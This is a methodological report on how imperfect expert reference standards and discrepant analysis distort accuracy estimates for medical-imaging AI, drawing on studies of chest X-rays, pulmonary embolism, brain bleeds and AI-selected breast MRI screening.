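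To test how accurate such verdicts are, researchers need cases where the answer is known from another source. *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance* (Huh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used chest X-rays of 50 people in Seoul with lung cancer confirmed by tissue examination, and of 50 people with clear CT scans. Ten experienced chest radiologists read the X-rays without knowing these results, and the researchers combined the readings in several ways.

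Every method missed more than a quarter of the cancers. The most experienced expert alone found 70%. Two panels that discussed their readings found 62% and 60%, but they consisted of different people, so the lower rates may not be due to the discussion. Adding voters barely helped. Majority votes of three experts found 65% on average, and votes of nine found 68%. If nine experts had each found 66% of the cancers, the rate of the other radiologists in the study, and had missed them independently, their majority vote would have found about 85%. The experts were evidently missing the same cancers. Eight of the 50 were not visible on the X-ray, and ribs, the heart or other structures obscured 23.

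Huh and colleagues then scored a commercial network and ten other radiologists against each answer key. The table shows three of the keys.

| Answer key | Radiologists' sensitivity | Network's sensitivity | Radiologists' specificity | Network's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue and CT | 66.4% | 82.6% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Vote of seven experts | 83.8% | 94.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| Discussion by three experts | 84.8% | 94.1% | 84.9% | 82.1% |

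The network beat the radiologists on both measures and raised no false alarms when scored against tissue and CT, but it raised more false alarms than they did when scored against either of the expert keys. The panel of three recognised about 30 of the 50 cancers, so the other 20 were counted as healthy, which brought the healthy group to about 70. The network had found roughly 12 of those 20 cancers, and under the panel's key they counted as false alarms. With 12 false alarms out of 70, its specificity falls to about 83%.

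Half of the people in this sample had cancer, which magnifies the effect on specificity. In a screening programme, few people have cancer, so the missed cases would be a tiny share of those the experts called healthy. The effect on sensitivity would remain, because the calculation excludes the cancers that experts miss, however rare the disease is.

Pathologists also disagree when they examine tissue. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience examined images of tissue from 792 skin lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions. When there was no majority, which happened for 9.1%, the most experienced pathologist chose the answer. Tissue is still a better check on a photograph than a second look at the photograph, because it contains information the photograph lacks.

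### Answers that are not in the photograph

Graders cannot recover through discussion what the camera did not record. For example, doctors judge swelling of the central retina with a stereoscopic examination or a three-dimensional scan, but Krause and colleagues had to infer the swelling from hard exudates, yellow deposits that often accompany it.

In *One Scale, Four Texts*, Rovai and Rovai (2026) compared referral decisions under different published grading rules. They turned the rules into software and applied them to photographs on which experts had already marked the lesions. Assuming that none of the retinas was swollen, England's screening rules and the 2017 version of the international scale both gave a definite decision for 570 eyes in one dataset, but the decisions differed for 153 of them. Without that assumption, both gave a definite decision for only 147 eyes, and the decisions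 matched for every one. All the disagreements were on eyes where the right decision depended on swelling that nobody could see.

Separate networks were also trained on labels from each set of rules, and each network followed its own set in 75% to 85% of the photographs where the labels differed. An English doctor and a network trained on international labels could therefore disagree about a referral even if both had read the photograph correctly.

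The written rules also have gaps. Taken literally, the 2017 international table gives no grade to an eye with haemorrhages and no microaneurysms, and the English rules give no retinopathy grade to an eye whose only abnormality is a hard exudate. Doctors fill such gaps from habit, usually without noticing. A programmer who turns the rules into labels has to choose how to fill them, and the network learns that choice.

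Neural networks and experts both misdiagnose some images. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained networks of five designs to identify eight kinds of skin lesion from magnified photographs. All five got the same 823 images wrong. If their errors had been spread at random, they would have shared between zero and three. The researchers showed 190 of these difficult images, along with 80 that every network had got right, to six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience. The dermatologists' diagnoses matched the label for 66.2% of the easy images and 29.6% of the difficult ones. Their majority vote missed every basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, among the difficult images.

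Wrong labels probably don't explain most of the failures. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 of the difficult images, and tissue examination had confirmed 245 of those labels. Blurring explained some of the failures but left many unexplained. These are shared errors, and six experts discussing the same photograph would probably not have corrected many of them.

### Keeping the experts' doubt in the score

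If some photographs have no certain answer, a study can include that uncertainty in its results instead of forcing a verdict. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, where networks had to choose among 419 skin conditions. Each case had ranked lists of possible diagnoses from six dermatologists. Earlier evaluations had merged these lists into one, giving higher-ranked diagnoses more weight, and treated the top condition as correct. Stutz and colleagues instead used the lists to generate many plausible answer keys and scored each network against all of them.

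In one case the dermatologists' lists pointed to both haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Either could come first, depending on the answer key. One network left melanoma out of its three suggestions and was right under 70% of the keys generated by one method. Another suggested both conditions and was right under all of those keys. With a single fixed key that put haemangioma first, the two networks would have received the same mark.

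The answer was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases, and a network's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable answer keys, enough to change which of two similar networks looks better. The scores also depend on how far the method assumes the dermatologists can be trusted, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of levels of trust.

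Two dermatologists also reviewed some of the most uncertain cases. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or unclear pictures, and only a little to mistakes. In a clinic, a doctor would ask the patient questions or order a test. Adjudication would still have produced a single answer for each of these cases, and it would have looked as certain as the answers for the other cases.

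A simpler option is to report results separately for cases where the experts agreed and cases where they disagreed. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Five radiologists had read each of 500 X-rays, and their majority view was the answer key. Three other radiologists and several general-purpose AI models then read the same images. If three of the five found an enlarged heart, the best guess is that another radiologist would agree with them about 60% of the time. On such X-rays an expert can expect to score about 60% and a coin toss 50%, so it is hard to distinguish an expert from random guessing by their scores.

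The results for spotting tubes, pacemakers and other devices, one of the easier tasks, fit this reasoning. The table shows the share of answers that matched the majority.

| Agreement among the five | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| Four of five | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| All five | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The models were 5 to 7 points behind the radiologists where the answer key was least certain and 26 points behind where it was most certain. For enlarged hearts, the gap almost disappeared in the overall figures. On a score that combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, Gemini 3 reached 0.66 and the radiologists 0.68. On the X-rays where all five agreed, Gemini 3 scored 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70, but that comparison is fragile because only six of those 162 X-rays showed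 an enlarged heart.

A network may therefore appear to match the experts because it was scored against answers on which the experts themselves could not agree. Some studies avoid this problem by leaving out the uncertain cases. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (2026) scored each human reader against the other two and dropped every case on which those two disagreed. This stops readers from helping to set the answers they are scored against, but it also removes many of the hard cases, where a network and a doctor are most likely to disagree.

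Sorting cases by agreement also relies on the majority being right. A network that detected something the five radiologists missed would be marked wrong, even on X-rays where all five agreed. In the Korean study, eight cancers were invisible on the X-ray. Radiologists would probably have agreed unanimously that those X-rays were normal, which would have placed them among the cases with the most trusted answers.

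## Lung clots and brain bleeds: re-examining only the disputed scans

Having several specialists read every image is expensive. In many studies, researchers therefore accept the answer when the network and the doctor agree, and have another reader decide only the disputed images.

Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, used this design for 249 videos from swallowed cameras. One doctor read each video with a network's help and another read it without. The researchers counted a finding as correct if both doctors recorded it, and a third doctor judged the rest. Doctors found 98.8% of 1,550 lesions with the network and 86.4% without it. The 1,550 exclude any lesion that both doctors overlooked.

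### Clots in the lung

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. It can be fatal, and doctors look for it on a CT scan taken while dye flows through those arteries. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial network from the company Aidoc on the scans of 3,316 patients at a Dutch academic hospital and compared its output with the reports written when the patients were treated. A single radiologist or qualified trainee had written each report, without help from any such network.

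The network and the reports agreed that 633 patients had a clot and that 2,588 did not. That left 95 disputed scans. A chest radiologist with more than ten years' experience and a medical doctor reviewed these independently, and another experienced radiologist decided the cases where they disagreed. All three could see the original report and the network's output.

| | Radiologists' reports | Network |
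|---|---|---|
| Clots missed | 60 | 23 |
| False alarms | 9 | 2 |
| Sensitivity | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| Specificity | 99.7% | 99.9% |

These errors add up to 94, one fewer than the number of disputes. The network was right in 69 of the 94 and the radiologists in 25. Of the 60 clots that the radiologists missed, 46 were in the smallest branches that the study distinguished, but two were in large arteries, where the network missed none.

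The same design does not always favour the network. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues describe an earlier study of the same software on 1,202 scans, in which one radiologist decided the correct answers after seeing both the report and the network's output. The network's specificity was 95.8%, compared with 99.1% for the radiologists, so it raised several times as many false alarms.

### Bleeding in the brain

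*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a larger share of its scans. The study used head CT scans of 3,902 patients at a Stockholm emergency hospital. An on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, had read each scan first, and a fully qualified radiologist had read it again within a few days. The researchers then ran three commercial networks on all the scans.

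Both radiologists and all three networks found no bleeding on 3,517 scans, and the researchers accepted those scans as negative. One of the researchers, a general radiologist, reviewed the other 385, including those that everyone had called positive, and a specialist in brain imaging settled any remaining doubts. They found bleeding on 176 of these scans and none on 209.

| Reader | Bleeds missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
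|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call radiologist | 24 | 21 | 86.4% | 99.4% |
| Second radiologist | 8 | 17 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Network A | 68 | 105 | 61.4% | 97.2% |
| Network B | 64 | 94 | 63.6% | 97.5% |
| Network C (Aidoc) | 17 | 39 | 90.3% | 99.0% |

Both radiologists missed eight bleeds that at least one network detected, and these were the second radiologist's only recorded misses. Without the networks, nobody would have reopened those scans, and the second radiologist would have scored 168 out of 168. The second radiologist's measured sensitivity fell to 95.5% only because three networks had also analyzed the scans, and a fourth might have lowered it further.

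Nobody knows how many bleeds all five readers missed. If ten of the 3,517 unreviewed scans (0.3%) showed a bleed, the second radiologist's sensitivity would drop to 90.3% and network C's to 85.5%. Järlevi and colleagues acknowledge that such misses could slightly inflate specificity and the share of negative readings that are correct. The effect on sensitivity would be much larger, because only 176 scans were known to show a bleed.

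### How a review of disputes raises the score

Statisticians call this practice discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. When researchers score a network against the expert alone, they count every disagreement as the network's error. A later review can remove some of those errors but cannot add any, because nobody re-examines the scans on which the network and the expert agreed. The network's overall score, sensitivity and specificity therefore each rise or stay the same, however poor the reviewer is.

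If a network and a radiologist agree on 900 of 1,000 scans, the network scores 90% against the radiologist. If a reviewer then settles the other 100 by tossing a coin, about 50 of the decisions will match the network, and its score will rise to about 95%, even though the reviewer has learned nothing about any patient. The FDA also notes that even a coin flip improves the apparent agreement.

In the lung clot study, the network matched the radiologists' reports on 97.1% of scans. Reviewing the 95 disputed scans raised this figure to 99.2%. Settling the disputes by coin toss would have raised it to about 98.6%, or roughly two-thirds of the increase from the review.

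Even if the reviewer made no mistakes, the score would be too high. The network's true error rate is *m*, in the notation used earlier, but the review finds only the errors the network makes alone, which occur at a rate of *m* − *b*. The score is therefore too high by *b*, the rate of shared errors. If a network makes 50 errors in 1,000 scans and shares 40 of them with the expert, the review finds only 10, so the network scores 99% although its true accuracy is 95%.

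The table uses the FDA's example of 220 invented people again to show how each measure changes when a perfect reference standard settles the nine cases where the new test and the older one disagree.

| New test | Scored against the older test | After settling the disputes | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Overall | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |

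Only one of the new test's eight errors still counts after the review, because the older test also made the other seven. The FDA calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an unreliable comparator.

The method became widespread in evaluating tests that detect an infection from its DNA. These tests were usually compared with culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the organism, but culture can miss infections. Some researchers defended the method, arguing that it usually gave a less biased specificity than scoring against culture did. In the FDA's example, the review shrinks the error in specificity from 2.2 points too low to 0.6 points too high, but the error in sensitivity grows from under 5 points to more than 11.

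Hadgu (2001) rejected the defence in *Discrepant analysis*, using a typical published example to show that the method could considerably overstate both measures. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* reports that the bias is usually upward and that its size depends on the accuracy of all the tests involved and the share of abnormal specimens.

Laboratories still differ in how they use such retests. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compared two tests for respiratory viruses and retested the disputed samples with a third. It treated the majority result as correct and scored both original tests against it. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* also used a third test, which agreed with the new test in 55 of 86 disputes. The paper reported that figure separately and left the original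 scores unchanged, because the third test could itself be wrong.

### What the disputes can still show

Reviewing only the disputed scans can show which side is right more often, provided the reviewers are accurate. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues argue that errors shared by the network and the radiologists would not have affected their comparison. This is correct for the difference in error counts. The network made 25 errors and the radiologists made 69, and any shared errors would add equally to both totals, leaving the difference at 44.

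The ratio of their errors is less certain. The radiologists appear to have made nearly three times as many errors as the network, but if both were also wrong on the same 50 scans, the totals would be 119 and 75, a ratio of about 1.6. If 1% of the 2,588 scans that both called clear contained a clot, the network's sensitivity would fall from 96.8% to 93.4% and the radiologists' from 91.6% to 88.4%. The network would still be ahead, but it would miss about one clot in fifteen, compared with one in thirty in the published figures.

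The comparison also depends on how the reviewers reached their verdicts. Hadgu argued that a new test should never help determine who has the disease. In the lung clot study, the network's answers helped select the scans for review. The reviewers then saw its output, which marked where it had found possible clots. A report of no clot has no such marks to direct a reviewer's attention.

*Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies in which incorrect AI output led radiologists to wrong decisions on mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays. Those radiologists were not settling disputes, but there is little reason to think reviewers are immune. The reviewers could also have been inclined to trust a colleague's report, so any bias could have favored either the AI or the original radiologist.

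If the network and the radiologists were equally accurate, the reviewers must have wrongly sided with the network in about 22 of the 94 disputes. That is a lot, but many of the disputes were about very small clots, on which experienced readers often disagree. Outside the smallest branches, the radiologists missed 14 clots and the network missed 7, which also suggests the network was more accurate, though the numbers are small.

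Järlevi and colleagues do not describe any step to hide which reader had flagged a scan, and they acknowledge that the networks' role in setting the answers may have biased the results. Some of the verdicts were probably easy, though. Network A wrongly marked 110 structures as bleeding, and 85 of them were either the falx, a fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain, or a large vein channel. A radiologist would recognise these as normal anatomy even if the network had marked them as bleeding.

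The researchers also calculated how well a radiologist and a network would do together, assuming that the radiologist would accept every correct alarm from the network and dismiss every false one. Adding network C would have raised the on-call radiologist's sensitivity from 86.4% to 96.0% with no loss of specificity. Järlevi and colleagues call this an upper bound and expect performance in real use to fall short of it.

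### Reopening some of the agreed scans

The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disputed cases, even with a reference standard. It recommends applying the reference standard to at least some of the undisputed cases too, such as a random sample. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for assessing tests without a perfect reference standard, likewise reports that resolving only the disputes, known as discrepant analysis, is not usually recommended, and describes proposals for modifying it.

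Suppose the lung clot researchers had also reopened a random 300 of the 2,588 scans that both sides called clear, and had found three clots. Each of the 300 represents about 8.6 scans, so the three clots suggest about 26 in the whole group. That would lower the network's sensitivity to 93.4%. The estimate is rough, because three clots in 300 scans are consistent with about 5 to 75 in all 2,588, or a sensitivity between 96% and 88%. A larger sample would narrow the range. This one would have required about 400 reviews instead of more than 3,000.

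Researchers can also hide the source of each reading, as one trial of heart measurements did. This is not enough if reviewers receive only disputed scans, because they then know that either the network or the radiologist marked each one abnormal. Mixing in scans on which the two agreed solves this and also provides the random sample. Having reviewers record their own reading before they see anyone else's helps too.

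Another safeguard is to set the reference standard in advance. If no accepted standard exists, the FDA suggests that an expert panel define the criteria independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen. For lung clots, two chest radiologists might read every scan without seeing the report or the network's output, with a third settling any disagreements. The network's output would then not affect which scans get a closer look.

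This takes far more work. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues, discussing a possible trial of radiologists working with the network, question whether joint readings of so many scans would be worthwhile when the network is already so accurate. But their accuracy figures come from a study design that cannot detect errors shared by the network and the radiologists, so the figures are a weak reason not to look for such errors.

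### Estimating both error rates without a reference standard

In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter published a method that needs no reference standard. It is a latent class model, which treats each person's true condition as unknown and estimates it from the pattern of test results. Hui and Walter used two tests on two groups of people, with the condition more common in one group than the other, whereas the method described earlier used three judges.

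The six unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the prevalence in each group. In each group, the two tests sort people into four categories: both positive, only the first positive, only the second positive, and both negative. The four counts must add up to the size of the group, so only three are independent. Two groups therefore give six independent counts, enough to solve for the six unknowns.

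Each count has its own equation. Let *p* be the prevalence in a group, *S* and *S′* the sensitivities of the network and the expert, and *C* and *C′* their specificities. If the two make errors independently among the sick and among the healthy, the share of people whom both call positive is:

*pSS′* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *C*)(1 − *C′*)

The first term covers sick people whom both detect, and the second covers healthy people whom both wrongly flag as sick. The other three categories have similar equations.

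In the earlier example, the network has 86% sensitivity and 96% specificity, and the expert has 90% for both. The table shows their expected results for 1,000 people in a setting where 10% have the disease and for 1,000 in a specialist clinic where 70% do.

| Prevalence | Both positive | Only network positive | Only expert positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 41 | 99 | 779 |
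| 70% | 543 | 71 | 117 | 269 |

Someone who saw only the eight counts could recover both prevalences and all four accuracy figures, assuming, as with the three judges, that both readers do better than chance. The second group helps because, if each reader is as accurate in one group as in the other, the counts change only with the mix of sick and healthy people. That condition is doubtful if patients at a specialist clinic have more advanced disease that is easier to see.

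Independence is harder to justify. In the example, the network and the expert would both miss only 1.4% of the sick if their errors were independent. Now suppose some cases are hard for everyone, so that both miss 8% of the sick, although their individual sensitivities are unchanged. The method would then estimate the network's sensitivity at 94% instead of 86%, and the expert's at 98% instead of 90%. It would also underestimate the prevalence in both groups, because it would count many of the sick people both missed as healthy. These wrong estimates fit all the counts exactly, so the data would not reveal the mistake.

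The brain bleed study gives a reason to expect this problem, because the bleeds that the on-call radiologist missed were evidently harder for the networks too. Network C found 93% of the bleeds that the on-call radiologist had found, but only 11 of the 16 that the on-call radiologist missed and the second radiologist found. Network B found 72% of the first group and none of the 16. These figures leave out the eight bleeds that were counted only because a network had flagged them.

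A model can allow for correlated errors, but this adds one unknown for the sick and another for the healthy, making eight unknowns to estimate from only six counts. The researcher then has to add tests, groups or assumptions. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well yet give very different accuracy figures, and recommends reporting results from a range of models. Keddie (2024) used latent class models to study tests for the causes of fever and ran simulations to measure how much the independence assumption affects the estimates.

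### What the rules ask of a reference standard

Under the FDA's nonbinding guidance for makers of yes-or-no tests, a reference standard must take no account of the result of the test under study. The answer keys in the lung clot and brain bleed studies would not qualify, because the networks' results determined which scans were reviewed. In such cases the FDA asks manufacturers to publish the original table of agreements and disagreements, report the outcome of any retests separately, and explain why they chose their comparator and what its limitations are.

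Other rules cover how researchers report their studies. STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, is meant to make reports complete and transparent. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, which set out the plan for an AI version, argued that the 2015 edition did not address the issues AI raises. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published the finished version as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*.

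*Diagnostic accuracy of ovarian cancer using convolutional neural network* points out that CLAIM, a 44-item checklist for AI in medical imaging, has no scoring system for the risk of bias. A clear report lets readers see that researchers reviewed only the disputed scans, but it doesn't make the resulting sensitivity any less inflated.

People who review collections of diagnostic studies use a tool called QUADAS to judge the risk of bias. *Assessing risk of bias and applicability* (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2023) explains its second version, which treats the reference standard as one of four areas. Reviewers answer questions about each area and rate its risk of bias as low, high or unclear. A bad answer prompts a closer look but does not automatically count against the study, since the flaw may be too small to matter. An extension called QUADAS-C covers studies that compare two or more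 tests.

According to the University of Bristol, a third version appeared in February 2026. It replaces the "reference standard" area with one called "target condition" and asks reviewers to describe an ideal trial for their question before assessing any real study. An ideal trial of the lung clot network would presumably apply the same reference standard to all 3,316 patients, including the 3,221 on whom the network and the radiologists agreed.

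## Mammograms that radiologists cleared and a network flagged

Rereading a scan cannot reveal a tumour that the scan does not show, so settling that kind of dispute takes a different test. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the first results of ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial that used one. The researchers ran a neural network on screening mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. They selected women whose mammograms the hospital's radiologists had cleared but the network had scored very high, and offered an MRI scan to a random half of those who agreed to take part. MRI with an injected contrast agent finds more breast cancers than mammography does, and it is no less sensitive in dense breast tissue, which can hide a tumour on a mammogram.

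Two radiologists at the hospital read every mammogram, and the second can see the first one's decision. If either finds it suspicious, two radiologists discuss whether to call the woman back for more tests. The trial left out anyone they called back, so every woman in it had received a normal result.

### From 59,354 women to 36 cancers

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Network scored the mammogram | 59,354 |
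| Very high score (top 6.9%) and eligible | 4,103 |
| Received an invitation | 3,821 |
| Joined the trial | 1,315 |
| Assigned to MRI | 663 |
| Had the scan | 559 |
| Scan showed something to follow up | 95 |
| Had a biopsy | 71 |
| Biopsy confirmed cancer | 36 |

The 36 cancers among 559 women amount to 64.4 per 1,000 scans, with a 95% confidence interval of 47 to 88. An earlier Dutch trial, DENSE, offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts and found 16.5 per 1,000. Most of the Swedish tumours were invasive, meaning they had grown into surrounding tissue. Their median size was 13 mm, and three of the 36 had reached the lymph nodes.

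The network was right to flag these 36 women, and the all-clear was wrong. The radiologists may still have read some of these mammograms correctly, because a tumour doesn't always show. Salim and colleagues noticed subtle suspicious signs on some of the mammograms in hindsight, and planned a separate study to find out whether radiologists could have recognised them.

The other 523 women had no confirmed cancer. MRI was clear in 464 of them and a biopsy was benign in 35. The remaining 24 had a finding on MRI but no biopsy, and most were still waiting for follow-up scans. So the radiologists' all-clear held, at least provisionally, for about 94% of the women the network had flagged. Counting the 24 unresolved findings, MRI led to further examination without a cancer diagnosis in about 106 women per 1,000. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives a figure of about 80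 per 1,000 for women who had MRI because of extremely dense breasts.

Two features of the trial probably raised the detection rate. The programme was offering these women MRI for the first time, so the scans could pick up tumours that had accumulated over years, and a second round would find fewer. Also, only a third of the women invited took part, and they may have had more reason to worry than the rest, such as relatives with breast cancer.

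Salim and colleagues roughly estimated what share of cancers the network's selection had captured. If the 559 women are the top 6.9%, they represent a screening population of about 8,100. At Swedish rates, about 16 women in such a population would be diagnosed before their next screening and about 41 at that screening, for a total of 57. The 36 cancers MRI found would be 63% of that total. This assumes that every tumour MRI found would otherwise have been diagnosed at or before the next screening, which is unlikely.

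### What a high score means

The score, called AISmartDensity, averages the outputs of three kinds of network. The risk model learned from mammograms of women without cancer to predict who would be diagnosed within the next five years. The masking model learned to rank normal mammograms by how hard radiologists had found them to read. The cancer-signs model learned to tell mammograms with cancer from normal ones, and the researchers combined it with a commercial product that does the same job. They put the outputs on a common scale and adjusted the result for age.

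A woman can therefore get a very high score without any suspicious spots on her mammogram. If her tissue is dense and her long-term risk is high, the radiologist can be right to report no sign of cancer, and the score can also be right in indicating that a cancer would be easy to miss and is more likely than average. The arithmetic of disagreement at the start of the report assumes that the network's score and the expert's report assess the same thing, which is only partly true here.

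In 16 of the 36 cancers that MRI found, the masking score or the risk score was higher than the score for cancer signs, so visible evidence of a tumour was not the largest part of the warning. An older evaluation, which judged the score by cancers diagnosed over three years, had suggested that the cancer-signs model alone would do about as well as all three models together. Masking seems to matter more when the score is judged by MRI, which shows tumours that are already present but that nobody has noticed. Thirty-six cancers are too few to measure how much more.

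### What happened to the women who were not scanned

The trial's main result came out at the end of November 2026. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the researchers followed all 1,315 participants for 27 months and counted "early detection failures", which were cancers diagnosed between screenings, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm, and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. The rate was 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it, or roughly 17 women against three. Most of the difference came from cancers diagnosed between screenings, which fell by 19.4 per 1,000.

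The network's scores did not lead to any examination of the women without MRI, so these women's outcomes also test the scores independently of MRI. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, a Swedish news report (Gudmundsson, 2026), gives the corresponding rate for women with low scores as just under 3 per 1,000. Radiologists had cleared both groups, yet late-detected cancer was about nine times as common in the group that the network had flagged. Even so, about 974 of every 1,000 flagged women had no such cancer in 27 months.

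MRI also found 36 cancers, or 54 per 1,000 women assigned to it, about twice the rate of detection failures in the group without MRI (26 per 1,000). Part of the difference comes from tumours that the next screening mammogram would have caught while they were still small, which did not count as failures. Other tumours might have taken longer than 27 months to appear. Some might never have caused symptoms, and finding those is called overdiagnosis, because the woman is treated for a disease that would not have harmed her. The published rates do not separate these three kinds of tumour.

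For that reason, finding many cancers is not enough to show that extra scans help. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes a study of women already known to be at high risk, in which MRI found more early cancers than mammography but did not reduce the number of advanced ones. The Swedish trial, which studied a different group, did reduce late detection. Its effect on deaths is unknown, and Gudmundsson notes that the researchers want longer follow-up to measure it. The network is still a research tool and is not approved for clinical use.

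The trial offered no MRI to women with low scores, so it cannot show how many cancers the radiologists and the network both missed, and it gives no figure for the network's sensitivity. The rate of just under 3 per 1,000 among low-scoring women counts only cancers that were diagnosed late, so it leaves out any that are still undiagnosed.

### When the alarm was false

Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, studied the opposite outcome, in which women with high scores stayed well. They ran two networks on about 130,000 screening mammograms from a Norwegian hospital. One was a commercial product from Lunit, a version of which also contributed to the Swedish score. The other came from the Norwegian Computing Center. Both were built to detect cancer, so a high score from either is closer to a claim that something suspicious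 is visible.

The researchers looked for examinations that both networks had placed in their top 5% and both radiologists had given the lowest of five suspicion scores. They kept those followed by two more clear screening rounds and no cancer diagnosis over up to six years, then drew 120 at random from the 252 that remained. If the networks had detected a real tumour, it would very probably have come to light in that time, so the radiologists were almost certainly right about these women and both networks wrong.

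The networks had marked only calcifications in about 70% of the 120 examinations. These tiny calcium deposits show up as white specks and are common in women with and without breast cancer. For comparison, the researchers took 120 cancers that screening had found and both networks had scored in the top 5%. Calcifications alone accounted for only 25% of these cancers. The most common sign was a spiculated mass, a lump with spikes radiating from its edge, which made up 29% of the cancers and did not appear among the false alarms. The calcifications also differed. Those in the healthy women were mostly faint and shapeless, and about a quarter were scattered throughout the breast, a pattern that none of the cancers showed.

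Two experienced radiologists reviewed the 120 false alarms together. They could compare the mammogram with earlier ones for only half of the women.

| Suspicion score given by the reviewers | With earlier mammograms | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (negative) | 56 | 35 |
| 2 (probably benign) | 4 | 24 |
| 3 (intermediate) | 0 | 1 |

In Norway, a score of 2 or more from either radiologist sends the case to a meeting that decides whether to call the woman back. Without the earlier images, 25 of the 60 healthy women would have gone to that meeting, instead of 4. The likely reason is that specks that have not changed in several years are probably harmless, and a single mammogram cannot show whether they have changed. A network that scores each examination separately cannot make that comparison, so at least some of the radiologists' advantage in these cases may have come from having more information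 rather than from reading the image better.

The reviewers knew that none of the 120 women had developed cancer, which probably made them more relaxed about what they saw. But they knew this about both halves, so it does not explain the difference between the halves.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often a network's alarm is false, because the researchers chose only false alarms. Martiniussen and colleagues report that slightly under 90% of all mammograms with scores in the top 5% involved no cancer. That figure includes alarms on which the radiologists agreed with the network, so the share must be higher among mammograms the radiologists cleared.

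### The chance of cancer when only the network raises an alarm

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, 70 (0.7%) have a cancer that screening could find. This is close to the rate in Sweden, where about 0.5% of women are diagnosed at screening and about 0.2% before the next screening. In this example, the network has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, and the radiologist has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 97%. The example assumes for now that their errors are independent among the women with cancer and among those without.

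The radiologist clears 25% of the 70 women with cancer, or 17.5, and the network flags 85% of those, or about 15. The network flags 5% of the 9,930 women without cancer, and the radiologist clears 97% of those, or about 482. So the network alone flags about 497 women, about 15 of whom have cancer.

In the notation used for the brain bleeds, with *p* for prevalence, *S* and *C* for the network's sensitivity and specificity, and *S′* and *C′* for the radiologist's, the chance of cancer after such an alarm is:

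*pS*(1 − *S′*) / [*pS*(1 − *S′*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *C*)*C′*]

With these numbers it comes to 3%. The table shows all four combinations, rounded to whole women.

| Who raises an alarm | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Only the network | 15 | 482 | 3% |
| Only the radiologist | 8 | 283 | 3% |
| Neither | 3 | 9,150 | 0.03% |

So 97% of the alarms raised only by the network are false, as are 97% of those raised only by the radiologist. Both figures are high because cancer is rare in a screening programme, not because networks have some special weakness. Even a small rate of false alarms among 9,930 healthy women produces far more alarms than 70 cancers can. Whichever of the two clears the mammogram will be right in about 97% of the disputes.

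Ignoring the network would still be a mistake. The network alone flagged 497 women, including about 15 of the 17 or 18 whose cancer the radiologist missed. A hospital that always sided with the radiologist would be right about almost all of these 497 women but would miss those 15 or so cancers. Before either reading, a woman's chance of cancer was 0.7%. It rises to 3% when only the network flags her, which is too low to justify a biopsy but may be high enough to justify another scan.

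Assuming independence probably overstates the network's usefulness, because the tumours that a radiologist misses are likely to be harder for a network too, as the missed brain bleeds were. If the network found only 7 of the 17 or 18 missed cancers, it could still reach an overall sensitivity of 85% by doing better on the rest, but the chance of cancer when only the network flags a mammogram would fall to 1.4%.

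### Cancers that appear between screenings

Some cancers that screening missed are found later as interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next planned screening, usually because the woman has noticed a lump or another symptom. Salim and colleagues put interval cancers at around 30% of all cancers in screened women. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, and screening programmes count them to measure their own quality.

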